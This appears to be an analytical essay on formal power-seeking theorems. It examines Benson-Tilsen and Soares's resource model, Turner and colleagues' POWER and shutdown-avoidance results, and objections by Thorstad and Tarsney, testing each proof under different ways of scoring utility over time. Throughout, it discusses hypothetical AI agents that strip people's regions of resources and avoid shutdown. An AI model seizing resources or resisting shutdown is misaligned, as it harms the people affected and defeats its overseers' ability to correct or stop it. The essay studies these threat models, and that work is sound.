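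None of the three theorems determines how much the agent takes. They guarantee at most that it performs one non-null action, which need not enlarge the pool of resources, since turning ten logs into one chair is also non-null. For example, a bridge builder with no interest in the forest has an optimal strategy that leaves nine of the ten trees standing. The theorems are therefore weaker than the claim with which Benson-Tilsen and Soares introduce their work, that under very general assumptions rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources".

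### The Bit Universe

The Bit Universe, a toy example in the same paper, comes closer to the broader claim. Each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X represents disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, either a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. The agent can also spend one unit of energy in a region to flip a bit there between 0 and 1. The utility of a region is the number of 1s it contains at the end, multiplied by a nonnegative weight.

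Burning a bit requires no energy, so it is a free lunch. Suppose the agent starts with no energy and gives region h a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight. If the other regions contain at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in region h.

To see why, suppose a strategy leaves two bits of region h unburned. If a 0 remains in another region, the agent could burn one of those two bits and use the energy to flip that 0. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned a bit elsewhere, because region h supplied at most m − 2 units of energy and there were at least m zeros to flip. It could have burned one of the two bits in region h instead. The bit it saved is either already a 1 or a 0 that it can flip by burning the other unburned bit. In each case the agent ends with an extra 1 in a region it values, so the original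 strategy wasn't optimal.

The agent may leave one bit of region h unburned because of ties. Suppose m = 3 and the other regions, all with weight 1, contain four 0s and two 1s. If the agent burns all three bits of region h, it can flip three 0s and finish with five 1s. If it burns two bits of region h and one of the 0s elsewhere, it can flip the remaining three 0s and also finish with five 1s.

This result is much stronger than Theorem 2, but it depends on the agent having enough use for the energy. If the other regions contained only one 0, the agent would need only one bit from region h and would be indifferent between burning the rest and leaving them alone.

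Giving region h a positive weight doesn't make the agent leave it alone. At most one 0 remains there at the end, because if there were two, the agent could burn one and flip the other. Suppose the inhabitants of region h like the pattern 1010 and the agent has no better use for energy elsewhere. The agent burns one 0 and flips the other, which leaves 111X or 1X11. The agent prefers this result because it has three 1s instead of two, but it destroys the pattern the inhabitants liked.

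A higher weight doesn't always protect a region's bits better than a lower one, either. Suppose a region with weight 1 contains a 1 and a region with weight 3 contains a 0. The agent burns the 1 to flip the 0, raising the total from 1 to 3. If a third region, with weight 2, contains a 0, the agent burns that 0 instead and finishes with a total of 4, even though the third region has more weight than the region with the 1.

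### People, trade and Earth's biosphere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then apply the model to people by supposing that humans live in region h. They conclude that a powerful agent would strip the region of resources if it were indifferent to what happens there, and would otherwise reshape the region to suit its own preferences. They expect people to dislike the result in both cases, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, rightly objects that the theorems do not establish this last premise.

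The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can mine Earth as well as the asteroids, so abundance elsewhere isn't enough to protect humanity. The agent would leave Earth alone only if taking its resources used up more than it gained. They consider that implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in plants and other biomass.

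These figures cover only what Earth offers. To argue that extraction would yield more than it uses, Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that humans already obtain a surplus from the biosphere. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, likewise limits its claim to resources useful enough to justify what is used to extract them. A defender of Tipler could add that a machine sent to Earth can't also work in the asteroid belt, so in the model's terms, mining Earth may be incompatible with the best strategy. But an agent that cares only about the final state has no reason to hurry, and could turn to Earth once it had used up the better sites.

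Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall had argued that intelligent machines would behave ethically because they benefit from cooperation and trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that the agent would trade, but only while it gains more from trade than from force. If it became strong enough to gain far more by covering the land with robotic laboratories, it would do so unless its utility function gave it a reason not to. This follows from the assumption that the agent maximises utility, but they don't prove a theorem about trade. Their model contains no other agents and represents people only through the rules for how their region responds, so whether the agent gains more from force than from trade depends on how those rules are written.

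Benson-Tilsen and Soares think designers could avoid the danger either by not building powerful agents that maximise a utility function or by choosing a utility function that gives the agent the right incentives for how it treats the regions where people live.

### A perfect optimiser outside its universe

The agent in the model always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient, whereas real programs must rely on heuristics and approximations. They argue that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of resources, a sufficiently powerful approximate one very likely would too, provided it could work out how. The theorems don't establish how capable an agent must be to find such a plan.

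The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so nothing that happens there can destroy it or make it more intelligent unless the modeller adds a special rule. For example, a rule could represent the agent's death by making its actions have no effect once certain regions enter certain states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such rules ad hoc. Their theorems concern only resources, but they conclude that powerful systems are likely to have incentives to preserve themselves as well as to amass resources.

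They also admit that real regions aren't independent. If cutting down the forest made the river flood and wash away the bridge, an agent that cared only about the bridge would have a reason to leave the forest standing. The proof of Theorem 1 would then fail, because changing what the agent does in one region would change how another region ends.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that theorems with such specific assumptions can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. He mistakenly lists this model among those that assume a discounted sum of rewards, but his objection still applies to its use of regions. His own model replaces the regions with a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes, and assigns utility only to those outcomes.

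In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider set of lotteries over outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some others, no agent that maximises expected utility does worse by choosing it, and some agents do better. If it extends the set of lotteries in every direction, every such agent does better unless it is indifferent among all outcomes. This parallels the difference between Theorem 1, where taking resources does no harm, and Theorem 2, where it strictly helps. But Tarsney proves that if nothing is known about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which of two the agent is more likely to choose.

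### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad restates the model with utility summed over time and lets the agent burn only 1s. His objections don't depend on either change. They concern what the agent wants and who determines it, not discounting.

Thorstad asks whether the theorems support the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that an agent indifferent to people would treat them badly, comparing this to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. For agents that do care about people, he thinks the theorems show only a familiar point about trade-offs, since almost everyone sometimes moves resources to where they do more good. A catastrophe would require much larger trade-offs, and moral philosophers have long proposed ways to prevent those, such as absolute prohibitions, priority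 for the worst off, aversion to risk and bounded utility.

One reply is that these proposals concern how an agent ought to choose, and a machine will follow them only if its designers succeed in building it to do so, which is the second of the two precautions that Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend. They also say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious, and they were answering people who denied even the simple case. This answers the charge that the result is unsurprising but not the question of scale, because Theorem 3 leaves open how much an agent that cares moderately about people would take from them.

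Thorstad also suggests simple repairs. The agent could estimate the probability q that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, then multiply the action's utility by q or q². Suppose a harmless action with q = 1 has utility 5, and a ruinous one with q = 0.01 has utility 1,000. Multiplying by q reduces the ruinous action's utility to 10, so the agent still prefers it, while multiplying by q² reduces it to 0.1. But if the ruinous action had utility 100,000, multiplying by q² would reduce it only to 10, and the agent would still prefer it. Thorstad also suggests that the agent could ignore every action whose q is below a threshold. This works however high an action's utility is, but only if the estimates of q are accurate. An agent that searches very many actions for the most valuable one is likely to find some whose q it has overestimated.

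He next objects that the agent doesn't choose the weights in the Bit Universe. Its designers presumably do, and they could easily give the human region a large weight, so resources would flow into that region instead of out of it. The best reply comes from the pattern 1010. A larger weight gives the agent a stronger reason to fill the region with 1s, which helps only if people want 1s. So the designers also have to specify correctly what makes the region good.

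Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later version of the paper, accepts that training sometimes produces the wrong goals. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. But he expects such errors to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and he argues that language models already understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that such systems won't take a badly worded goal literally, but it is weak evidence about how one would act, because the model only described what it would do.

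Thorstad's third objection is that the agent is a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but with preferences as crude as counting 1s. An agent with richer preferences might recognise the moral reasons against ruinous trade-offs and act on them. The best reply is that only the Bit Universe assumes such crude preferences. In the three theorems, the utility of a region can be any function of its state, however complicated. An agent may also understand a moral reason without being moved by it. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue this about superintelligent agents, but insists that they must provide the argument, which the theorems don't include.

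Richer preferences limit what Theorem 3 can show. The more an agent cares about what happens to people, the larger Δ is for the region where they live, and the more the agent must be able to gain elsewhere before the theorem applies. If no possible gain elsewhere exceeds Δ, the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to take anything from those people.

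## Do the resource theorems hold when utility is summed over time?

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model the agent can take as long as it likes, because only the state in which the history ends counts. Thorstad's 2024 restatement takes this freedom away. His agent maximises the undiscounted total

U = Σₜ Σᵣ Uᵣ(sᵣₜ),

which adds up the utility of every region r at every step t, up to a fixed last step. He presents the formula as part of a summary of the original model, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "the value of a history is the value of its final state". Thorstad's 2026 version leaves the resource model out and offers a longer draft, with his case against it, on request. Neither he nor Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare the two scores, but the definitions are enough to check each theorem under both.

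### The end of the curve and the area under it

Final-state utility is the agent's utility at the last step of a history, and total utility is the sum of its utility over every step. Suppose the bridge builder values a standing bridge at 1 and the history lasts 20 steps. A bridge that stands from step 5 and one that stands from step 19 both give a final-state utility of 1, but the first gives a total of 16 and the second a total of 2.

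Both scores can be written as sums over time, one of changes in utility and the other of levels. As with the farmer's barn, the changes from step to step add up to the final value minus the initial one. Thorstad's agent adds up levels, so it matters how long each level lasts.

Summing utility over time can protect a region. Suppose the agent clears a forest that it values at 1 per step, and the forest grows back just before the end. Final-state utility is unchanged, but the total falls by 1 for every step the ground was bare. Or suppose the agent can use a region's fuel either for a lamp worth 1 at every step or for a firework worth 10 that lasts a single step. If only the final state counts, the agent does best to have the firework burning at the last step. If the total counts and there are more than ten steps, the lamp is better.

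### Who decides when to stop

In the original model, the agent decides when to halt. With finitely many possible final states, final-state utility still has a maximum, but total utility generally has none. If every state has positive utility, the lowest utility is some number m above zero, and each step the agent delays the final HALT adds at least m to the total. For any plan, a longer one is therefore better, and no plan is even ε-optimal, as with the farmer's compounding grain.

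Negative utilities cause the opposite problem. If we subtract 2 from the bridge builder's utilities, a standing bridge is worth −1 and a missing one −2. An agent that maximizes final-state utility still builds the bridge. For an agent that maximizes total utility, every further step lowers the total, so it does best to halt at once without building anything. Subtracting a constant therefore doesn't affect the original agent, but it determines whether the summing agent runs forever or halts at once.

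The theorems also become vacuous. Theorem 2 compares a plan with u, the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources. If the agent can make its total as large as it likes by halting later, u doesn't exist. The claim that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region is still true, but only because there are no optimal strategies.

Thorstad avoids all this by fixing the last step in advance. Every plan then has the same length, so adding a constant to the utility function raises every plan's total by the same amount. He acknowledges that this restriction matters, noting that a later model of power-seeking, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, includes a discount rate to remove it.

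### Theorems 1 and 2 with a fixed number of steps

Suppose T steps follow the starting state, so that the states run from 0 to T and every plan shares state 0. Theorem 1 then needs almost no change. Adding the cheap lunch doesn't change the agent's actions in any other region, so those regions pass through the same states at the same times and have the same total as well as the same final value. The region the agent is indifferent to contributes a constant at every step. The new strategy is therefore as good as the old one under either score, provided the lunch fits into T steps.

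Theorem 2 also carries over. Let u now be the largest total the agent can achieve in the other regions without this region's resources. Suppose some plan for the other regions has a total above u, and a compatible cheap lunch supplies the resources the plan needs in time. Then combining the two beats every strategy that takes only null actions in this region, so every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

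Thorstad's wording of Theorem 2 doesn't establish this result, because it omits the plan that spends the new resources. He takes the best strategy that gains nothing from the region, adds a cheap lunch there, and keeps the actions in all other regions the same. The theorem requires this combination to be worth more than the strategy alone. But the other regions haven't changed, and an indifferent agent gives no value to changes in this one, so the two are always worth the same and the condition can never hold. In the bridge builder example, the agent fells a tree and never uses the log. The condition could hold if strategies were rules that respond to new resources, such as "build when there is a log", but Thorstad defines them as lists of the actions and allocations for each step.

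Thorstad's Theorem 3 has the same gap, with an odder result. It requires the combination to be worth more than the strategy alone by more than Δ, the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. Since only this region changes, the agent can meet the condition only if the cheap lunch improves the region by a total of more than Δ over the whole period. An agent that tends a forest because it values the forest would fit this condition. Thorstad describes it as gaining utility "by pillaging the region", which is closer to what the original theorem covers. These mistakes don't affect his philosophical objections, but anyone who wants to know how summing affects the theorems has to start from the 2016 versions.

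### A larger allowance in Theorem 3

In the original Theorem 3, the plan for the other regions must be worth more than u + Δ, where Δ allows for the worst possible damage to the region in the final state. Under the total, the agent may lose Δ at every step from 1 to T. The condition must therefore be that the plan's total elsewhere exceeds

u + TΔ.

The proof then works as before. If the region is in its worst state at every step after the start, it contributes T times its lowest utility. Adding TΔ gives T times its highest utility, and no strategy that leaves the region's resources alone can get more than this from the region.

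Without the factor T, the theorem is false. Suppose an intact forest is worth 1 per step to the agent, a felled one is worth nothing, and building the bridge takes every tree. If the agent fells the forest at step 1, it loses 1 per step from then on and, starting at step 3, gains 1.5 per step from the bridge.

| Steps (T) | Loss from the forest | Gain from the bridge | Change in the total | Change in final-state utility |
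|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 27 | +7 | +0.5 |

Here Δ is 1. At T = 3 the bridge adds 1.5, which is more than Δ, so a theorem with the old allowance would imply that every optimal strategy fells the forest. But felling it lowers the total by 1.5. For general T, felling the forest changes the total by 1.5(T − 2) − T = 0.5T − 3, which is positive only when T exceeds 6. The corrected condition, 1.5(T − 2) > T, gives the same threshold.

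The same calculation applies if the agent fells the forest later, with T replaced by the number of steps from felling to the end. An agent that sums utility therefore fells the forest immediately or not at all, and leaves it alone once six or fewer steps remain. An agent scored on the final state has no reason to fell early and can wait until step T − 2.

Theorem 2 keeps its wording, but it can depend on the horizon in the same way. Suppose the agent places no value on the forest but has a ferry worth 1 per step, which it must scrap at step 1 to make room for the bridge. Under final-state utility, the logs are useful once T reaches 3. Under total utility, they are useful only if T exceeds 6, because until then the bridge hasn't made up for the loss of the ferry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that acquiring resources can take time and that an evaluation has to account for this.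 Total utility does, whereas delay lowers final-state utility only when the agent runs out of steps.

### The Bit Universe with a clock

In the Bit Universe, the agent can burn one bit and flip one bit per region at each step, and energy from burning a bit becomes available at the next step. Suppose a region the agent doesn't care about contains four ordered bits, all 1s, and another region, with weight 1, contains four 0s. The agent starts with no energy. The best it can do is burn the four 1s and use the energy to flip the four 0s.

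| Utility in state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Start one step later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 26 |
| Start five steps later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

All three plans end with a utility of 4, so they are equally good if only the final state counts. If utility is summed over time, each step of delay reduces total utility by 4, so the only optimal plan takes resources from the region the agent is indifferent to as fast as the rules permit.

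To act sooner, the agent may burn a bit in a region it cares about and spare one in a region it doesn't. Suppose region h has weight 0 and two 1s left to burn. Region A has weight 1 and contains a single 1, and regions B and C each have weight 10 and a single 0. All other bits are already disordered. The agent could burn h's two bits in turn, flipping B's bit at one step and C's at the next, and finish with a utility of 21. Or it could burn one bit in h and the bit in A at the same time, flip both 0s together, and finish with 20. The quicker plan gains 10 by flipping C's bit one step sooner, but loses 1 per step by burning A's bit. Over T steps, it therefore has the larger total whenever T is below 10. The slower plan, which leaves region A intact, always has the higher final-state utility.

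Thorstad says that agents in the Bit Universe "will always strictly prefer" to burn bits in regions with lower weights if this lets them flip bits in regions with higher ones. This isn't true under the total he uses. Suppose the weights are 1 and 1.1, and an agent with T steps left burns a 1 in the first region to flip a 0 in the second. The loss starts one step before the gain, so the total changes by 1.1(T − 1) − T. This is positive only when T is above 11, so an agent with ten steps left does better to leave both bits alone.

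Thorstad's other change to the example, that the agent can burn only 1s, has a larger effect on regions the agent values. Suppose a region with positive weight contains the pattern 1010, and there are no bits to burn or flip anywhere else. In the original example, the agent burns one 0 to flip the other and ends with three 1s, so the pattern disappears whether the score is the final state or a total over enough steps. Under Thorstad's rule, the agent would have to burn a 1 to flip a 0. It would have only one 1 for a step, then finish with two, as many as it started with. Compared with doing nothing, its final-state score would be the same and its total would be lower. So an agent that follows Thorstad's rules and sums utility leaves this pattern alone. Thorstad quotes Benson-Tilsen and Soares's remark that their agent leaves no region alone, but that remark depends on their rule that the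 agent can burn 0s.

### An endless horizon

If T is infinite, all three plans in the table have an infinite total utility, so the total can't rank them, but the average utility per step can. The agent can burn each bit only once, and every flip uses up a unit of energy, so it can make only finitely many changes to the Bit Universe. After the last change, the utility stays constant, so the average over infinitely many steps equals the utility of that final state. The average therefore ranks these plans exactly as final-state utility does.

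A finite delay doesn't change the average either. An agent that starts burning bits after a million steps still has an average of 4. This brings back the waiting problem. Putting off the start by one more step never lowers the average the agent can still achieve, but an agent that always puts it off ends up with an average of 0. In the original model a plan has to end, so an optimal plan can't put off the work forever.

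The overtaking criterion removes this indifference. The plan that starts at once gets 4 ahead of the plan that starts a step later and stays 4 ahead, so it ranks higher. In general, overtaking ranks plans in the Bit Universe first by the utility of their resting state and then by how much utility they lose on the way there. This is Ramsey's method of measuring shortfalls from bliss, with the best resting state as bliss. Measured against 4 per step, the three plans in the table have total shortfalls of 14, 18 and 34. The agent can stop making changes at any time, so no state along the way is better than the best resting state. Every step spent below that level adds at least some fixed positive amount to the shortfall, so some plan has the smallest shortfall, and that plan is a best policy. In the example with regions A, B and C, the best plan is the slower one, because a lasting gain of 1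 per step eventually outweighs a single gain of 10.

A region in the full model might alternate between two states forever, and then the average utility differs from the value of any state in which the agent could have halted. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that all sets are finite, including the set of possible resources, so the states of the regions and the contents of the pool form a finite model. Such a model always has an average-optimal policy and a Blackwell-optimal policy. The farmer's problem of postponing the meal forever can't arise here because it requires a stock that grows without limit.

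Theorem 3 also returns to its original form when utility is averaged over time. Dividing u + TΔ by T gives the average utility the agent can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, plus Δ. If the region's resources make possible a plan with a higher average than this sum, every average-optimal strategy takes something from the region.

### What the agent will give up, and how much it takes

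Over an endless future, an agent that compares running totals accepts any finite loss in return for a lasting gain. If it loses C once and gains g more at every later step, it recovers the loss after C/g steps and is ahead from then on. At a hundredth of a unit per step, recovering a loss of a million units takes a hundred million steps. With a fixed horizon, the agent refuses losses that it has no time to recover. An agent scored only on the final state accepts even those losses, provided they don't affect that state.

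A longer horizon doesn't make the agent accept a trade that lowers its utility at every step. If felling the forest loses 1 unit of utility per step forever and the bridge adds 0.9, the total is lower for every T. The forest is safe from this agent as long as nothing it could build with the timber adds more than 1 per step. That figure, and whether the agent has any use for timber, depend on its utility function and not on which of the two scores it uses. Most of Thorstad's objections concern the utility function. Tarsney's decision-tree results also don't depend on which score is used if each outcome in the tree is a complete history, because the agent may then assign utilities to histories by either method.

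The score can greatly change how much the agent takes, though. Suppose a bridge lasts ten steps and then collapses, and each replacement needs another log. The agent is indifferent to the forest of ten trees and values a standing bridge at 1. If only the final state counts, one tree is enough, as long as the agent builds within ten steps of the end. If the total counts and T = 101, the agent can have its first bridge standing at step 2 and needs ten bridges in a row to cover the hundred steps from then on, so every optimal strategy fells the whole forest. Theorem 2 guarantees only the first tree.

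## What happens to results on power-seeking as discounting disappears?

The resource theorems concern one agent with a known utility function. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goal to find which actions are optimal for most goals. They conclude that most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open and, if it maximises average reward, to avoid shutdown. Their model is a finite MDP with a reward for each state, and they treat the discount factor γ as a variable.

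Suppose a robot must choose between shutting down forever and entering a corridor. If it enters, it passes through two sections in turn, then picks one of nine rooms and stays there forever.

### Visits and relabelled rewards

A policy's visit distribution lists how often the agent visits each state, counting a visit t steps ahead as γᵗ. With γ = 1/2, a robot that shuts down makes 1 visit to its starting state and 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1 visit to shutdown. A robot that goes to a room makes 1 visit to the start, 1/2 to the first section of the corridor, 1/4 to the second and 1/4 to the room. The policy's discounted total is the sum of each state's visits times its reward. An agent has more options in one state than in another if it can choose from a larger set of visit distributions there.

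Turner and colleagues say that a result holds for "most" goals when it holds for most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can end up in shutdown, room A or room B, and the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Of the six ways to assign them, two give shutdown the highest reward and four give it to a room, so ending up in a room is best for most goals. Their theorems hold for every starting set of rewards, and they also apply to probability distributions over reward functions. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, relabelling the states doesn't change the distribution, so the theorems directly compare the probability that a room is best with the probability that shutdown is.

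In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. The right-hand room has two states in which the agent can stay. In the left-hand room, the agent can stay in only one of the two corresponding states and must leave the other at once. Everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right. So if some assignment of rewards makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes going right strictly better. Among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many therefore favour going right as going left, whatever the discount factor γ.

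This argument needs an exact match, including the timing of each visit, and Turner and colleagues admit that such symmetries are hard to satisfy. The robot's choice has no such match, because shutdown puts all the robot's later visits in a single state, whereas every route to a room includes two steps in the corridor.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

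POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for s, V\* is the best discounted total the agent can achieve from s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is.

POWER includes the factor (1 − γ)/γ because the best total usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In a state the agent can never leave, with an expected reward of 1/2, the expected total is 5 for γ = 0.9, 50 for γ = 0.99 and 500 for γ = 0.999. Subtracting the current state's reward leaves future rewards with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor rescales these weights to add up to 1, so POWER is the expected value of the best weighted average of future rewards and stays finite.

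Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three states, with each state's reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. In the terminal state the agent can only stay, so POWER is the mean of one draw, 1/2. From the free state it can stay or move to a second state and stay there, so POWER is the mean of the better of two draws, 2/3.

The agent can stay in the third state or visit a neighbour, but it must return immediately after each visit. If the third state's reward a is at least as large as the neighbour's reward b, the agent stays and its weighted average is a. Otherwise it alternates, starting with the neighbour, and its weighted average is (b + γa)/(1 + γ). Both averages equal [max(a, b) + γa]/(1 + γ), so the expected value is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

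| γ | Terminal state | State with a neighbour it can only visit | Free state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

The limit for the third state is 7/12, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3, because the agent can spend only half its time with the neighbour. This restriction matters less with heavy discounting, since the next step gets most of the weight.

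Reversible moves also matter less as γ rises. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the reward is always 1 in shutdown and 0 everywhere else, no state has more POWER than shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore compare POWER by the same vote over relabellings, and prove that a state with more options always gets at least as many votes as a state with fewer.

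### Where an average-optimal agent ends up

To deal with shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise average reward per step. This average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. A recurrent state distribution lists these shares, and it equals the limit of (1 − γ) times the visit distribution as γ approaches 1. If a robot settles in a room, the share is 1 for that room and 0 for every other state, including the corridor. If an agent alternates between two states, the share is 1/2 for each.

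Theorem 6.13 of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" compares two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about, D and D′. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states turns every member of D′ into a member of D, and that no state in D or D′ appears in any other recurrent state distribution that is uniquely best for some reward function. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an average-optimal member. If D also has a member that the swap doesn't produce and that is uniquely best for some reward function, the same claim with D and D′ exchanged is false.

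Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay, such as shutdown. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most distributions over reward functions, an average-optimal outcome is at least as likely to lie outside the first state as in it. If the agent can reach two others, it is not true that for most distributions the outcome is at least as likely to lie in the first state as outside it.

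The corollary gives no exact probability, but we can calculate one in a simple case. Suppose the only lasting outcomes are k states, including shutdown, in which the agent can stay, and their rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is average-optimal with probability 1/k. For the robot, with nine rooms and shutdown, this is 10%. In Pac-Man, where Turner and colleagues treat "game over" as a terminal state, the player can reach thousands of other outcomes by staying alive.

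The corollary covers where an agent ends up, not which states it passes through. An average-optimal robot may well pause in the middle of a room and then leave. But it can't leave shutdown, so a robot that does best elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether.

### What the average leaves out

An average-optimal agent ignores any temporary loss of utility on the way to the state it prefers, while an agent that discounts or sums utility over a fixed number of steps takes that loss into account.

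Suppose all the robot's rewards are independent draws between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, it looks only at the next state, and shutdown and the first section of the corridor are equally likely to have the higher reward. For other values of γ, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/2 − 0.4γ². Now suppose instead that the first section of the corridor always costs the robot 100:

| γ | Shutdown optimal, ordinary corridor | Shutdown optimal, corridor costs 100 |
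|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 17.6% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 10.8% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 10.1% | 20.1% |
| 0.9999 | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Average reward | 10% | 10% |

With a penalty of 100 for taking the corridor, a robot with γ = 0.99 always shuts down, while an average-optimal robot does so only 10% of the time. A larger penalty would make a robot with a higher γ always shut down too. So would summing rewards over only 100 steps, because no room can provide enough reward in that time to make up for the penalty of 100.

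Small costs also matter when the two choices are nearly equally good under most goals. Suppose one of the robot's 13 states has a reward of −1 and the rest have 0. If the −1 is on shutdown, the corridor is better. If it is on either section of the corridor, shutdown is better for a robot with any γ strictly between 0 and 1. The choices are equally good in the other ten cases, so shutdown is better in two cases and the corridor in one. An average-optimal robot ignores rewards in the corridor, so for it the corridor is better in one case and shutdown in none.

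Overtaking and Blackwell optimality both count the −1, so shutdown is best under them too. The result of the vote over relabellings can therefore differ between an average-optimal agent and a Blackwell-optimal one. If rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, this difference has probability zero, because it requires an exact tie in average reward.

Thorstad overlooks this in his 2026 restatement, which covers only γ below 1. He concludes that in Turner and colleagues' main example, going left does at least as well as shutdown on most reward functions for every γ, but the theorem he cites doesn't imply that. An agent that goes left must pass through the entrance and then the one state where it can stay, so a single reward of −1 again gives shutdown a two-to-one win. His objections concern relabelling itself, so they don't depend on this step.

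### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their model doesn't include resources, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a resource pool in theirs. Turner and colleagues leave for future work how average-optimal behaviour relates to optimal behaviour when γ is just below 1. They also say they don't yet understand formally whether agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

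One way to prove the conjecture would be to show that a rich agent can reach a relabelled copy of every lasting outcome a poor agent can reach, plus others. This may be hard in practice, because irregular randomness in the environment can keep the poor agent's outcomes from matching the rich agent's.

Even a proof that resources increase POWER wouldn't be enough, because the action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. But when rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3.

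Thorstad adds that wanting POWER is compatible with almost any goal. An agent may want to be in the best position to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He also points out that avoiding shutdown matters mainly for an agent that is already doing harm. It explains why people couldn't stop the agent, but not why the agent would want to disempower humanity. This objection seems right about the theorems, though an agent that resists shutdown would be a problem for its designers even if it didn't want to control anyone.

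### Dreamland

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, each of which might be a different way of counting sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other rooms, so by Turner and colleagues' own reasoning, most agents should enter it.

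Suppose Dreamland has 81 states in which the robot can stay, and there are still nine ordinary rooms. If rewards are independent, there is a 90% chance that the best of the 90 lasting outcomes is in Dreamland. Yet a robot in Dreamland affects the outside world no more than one that has shut down.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by telling their agents about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second reply, but it would mean no longer using the number of states to predict what agents do. Anyone who treats the 81 ways of counting sheep as a single outcome would also have to explain why the nine rooms should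 not be treated the same way.

A defender of Turner and colleagues can reply that many goals concern the outside world, where different states contain different things, and that few goals depend on how a machine counts sheep. Dreamland would then count once, and shutdown arguments would survive. But the theorems don't establish which goals agents are likely to have. The result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the robot saw no difference between the nine rooms either, shutdown would be optimal half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

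Dreamland would also be an odd safety measure, because an agent that preferred it would go there at once and never do the work its designers built it for.

### Are relabelled goals likely goals?

Each relabelling gets an equal vote, and Thorstad denies that we can learn much from this about any real agent, because an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. It will shut down, even though most relabellings of its values would make it avoid shutdown.

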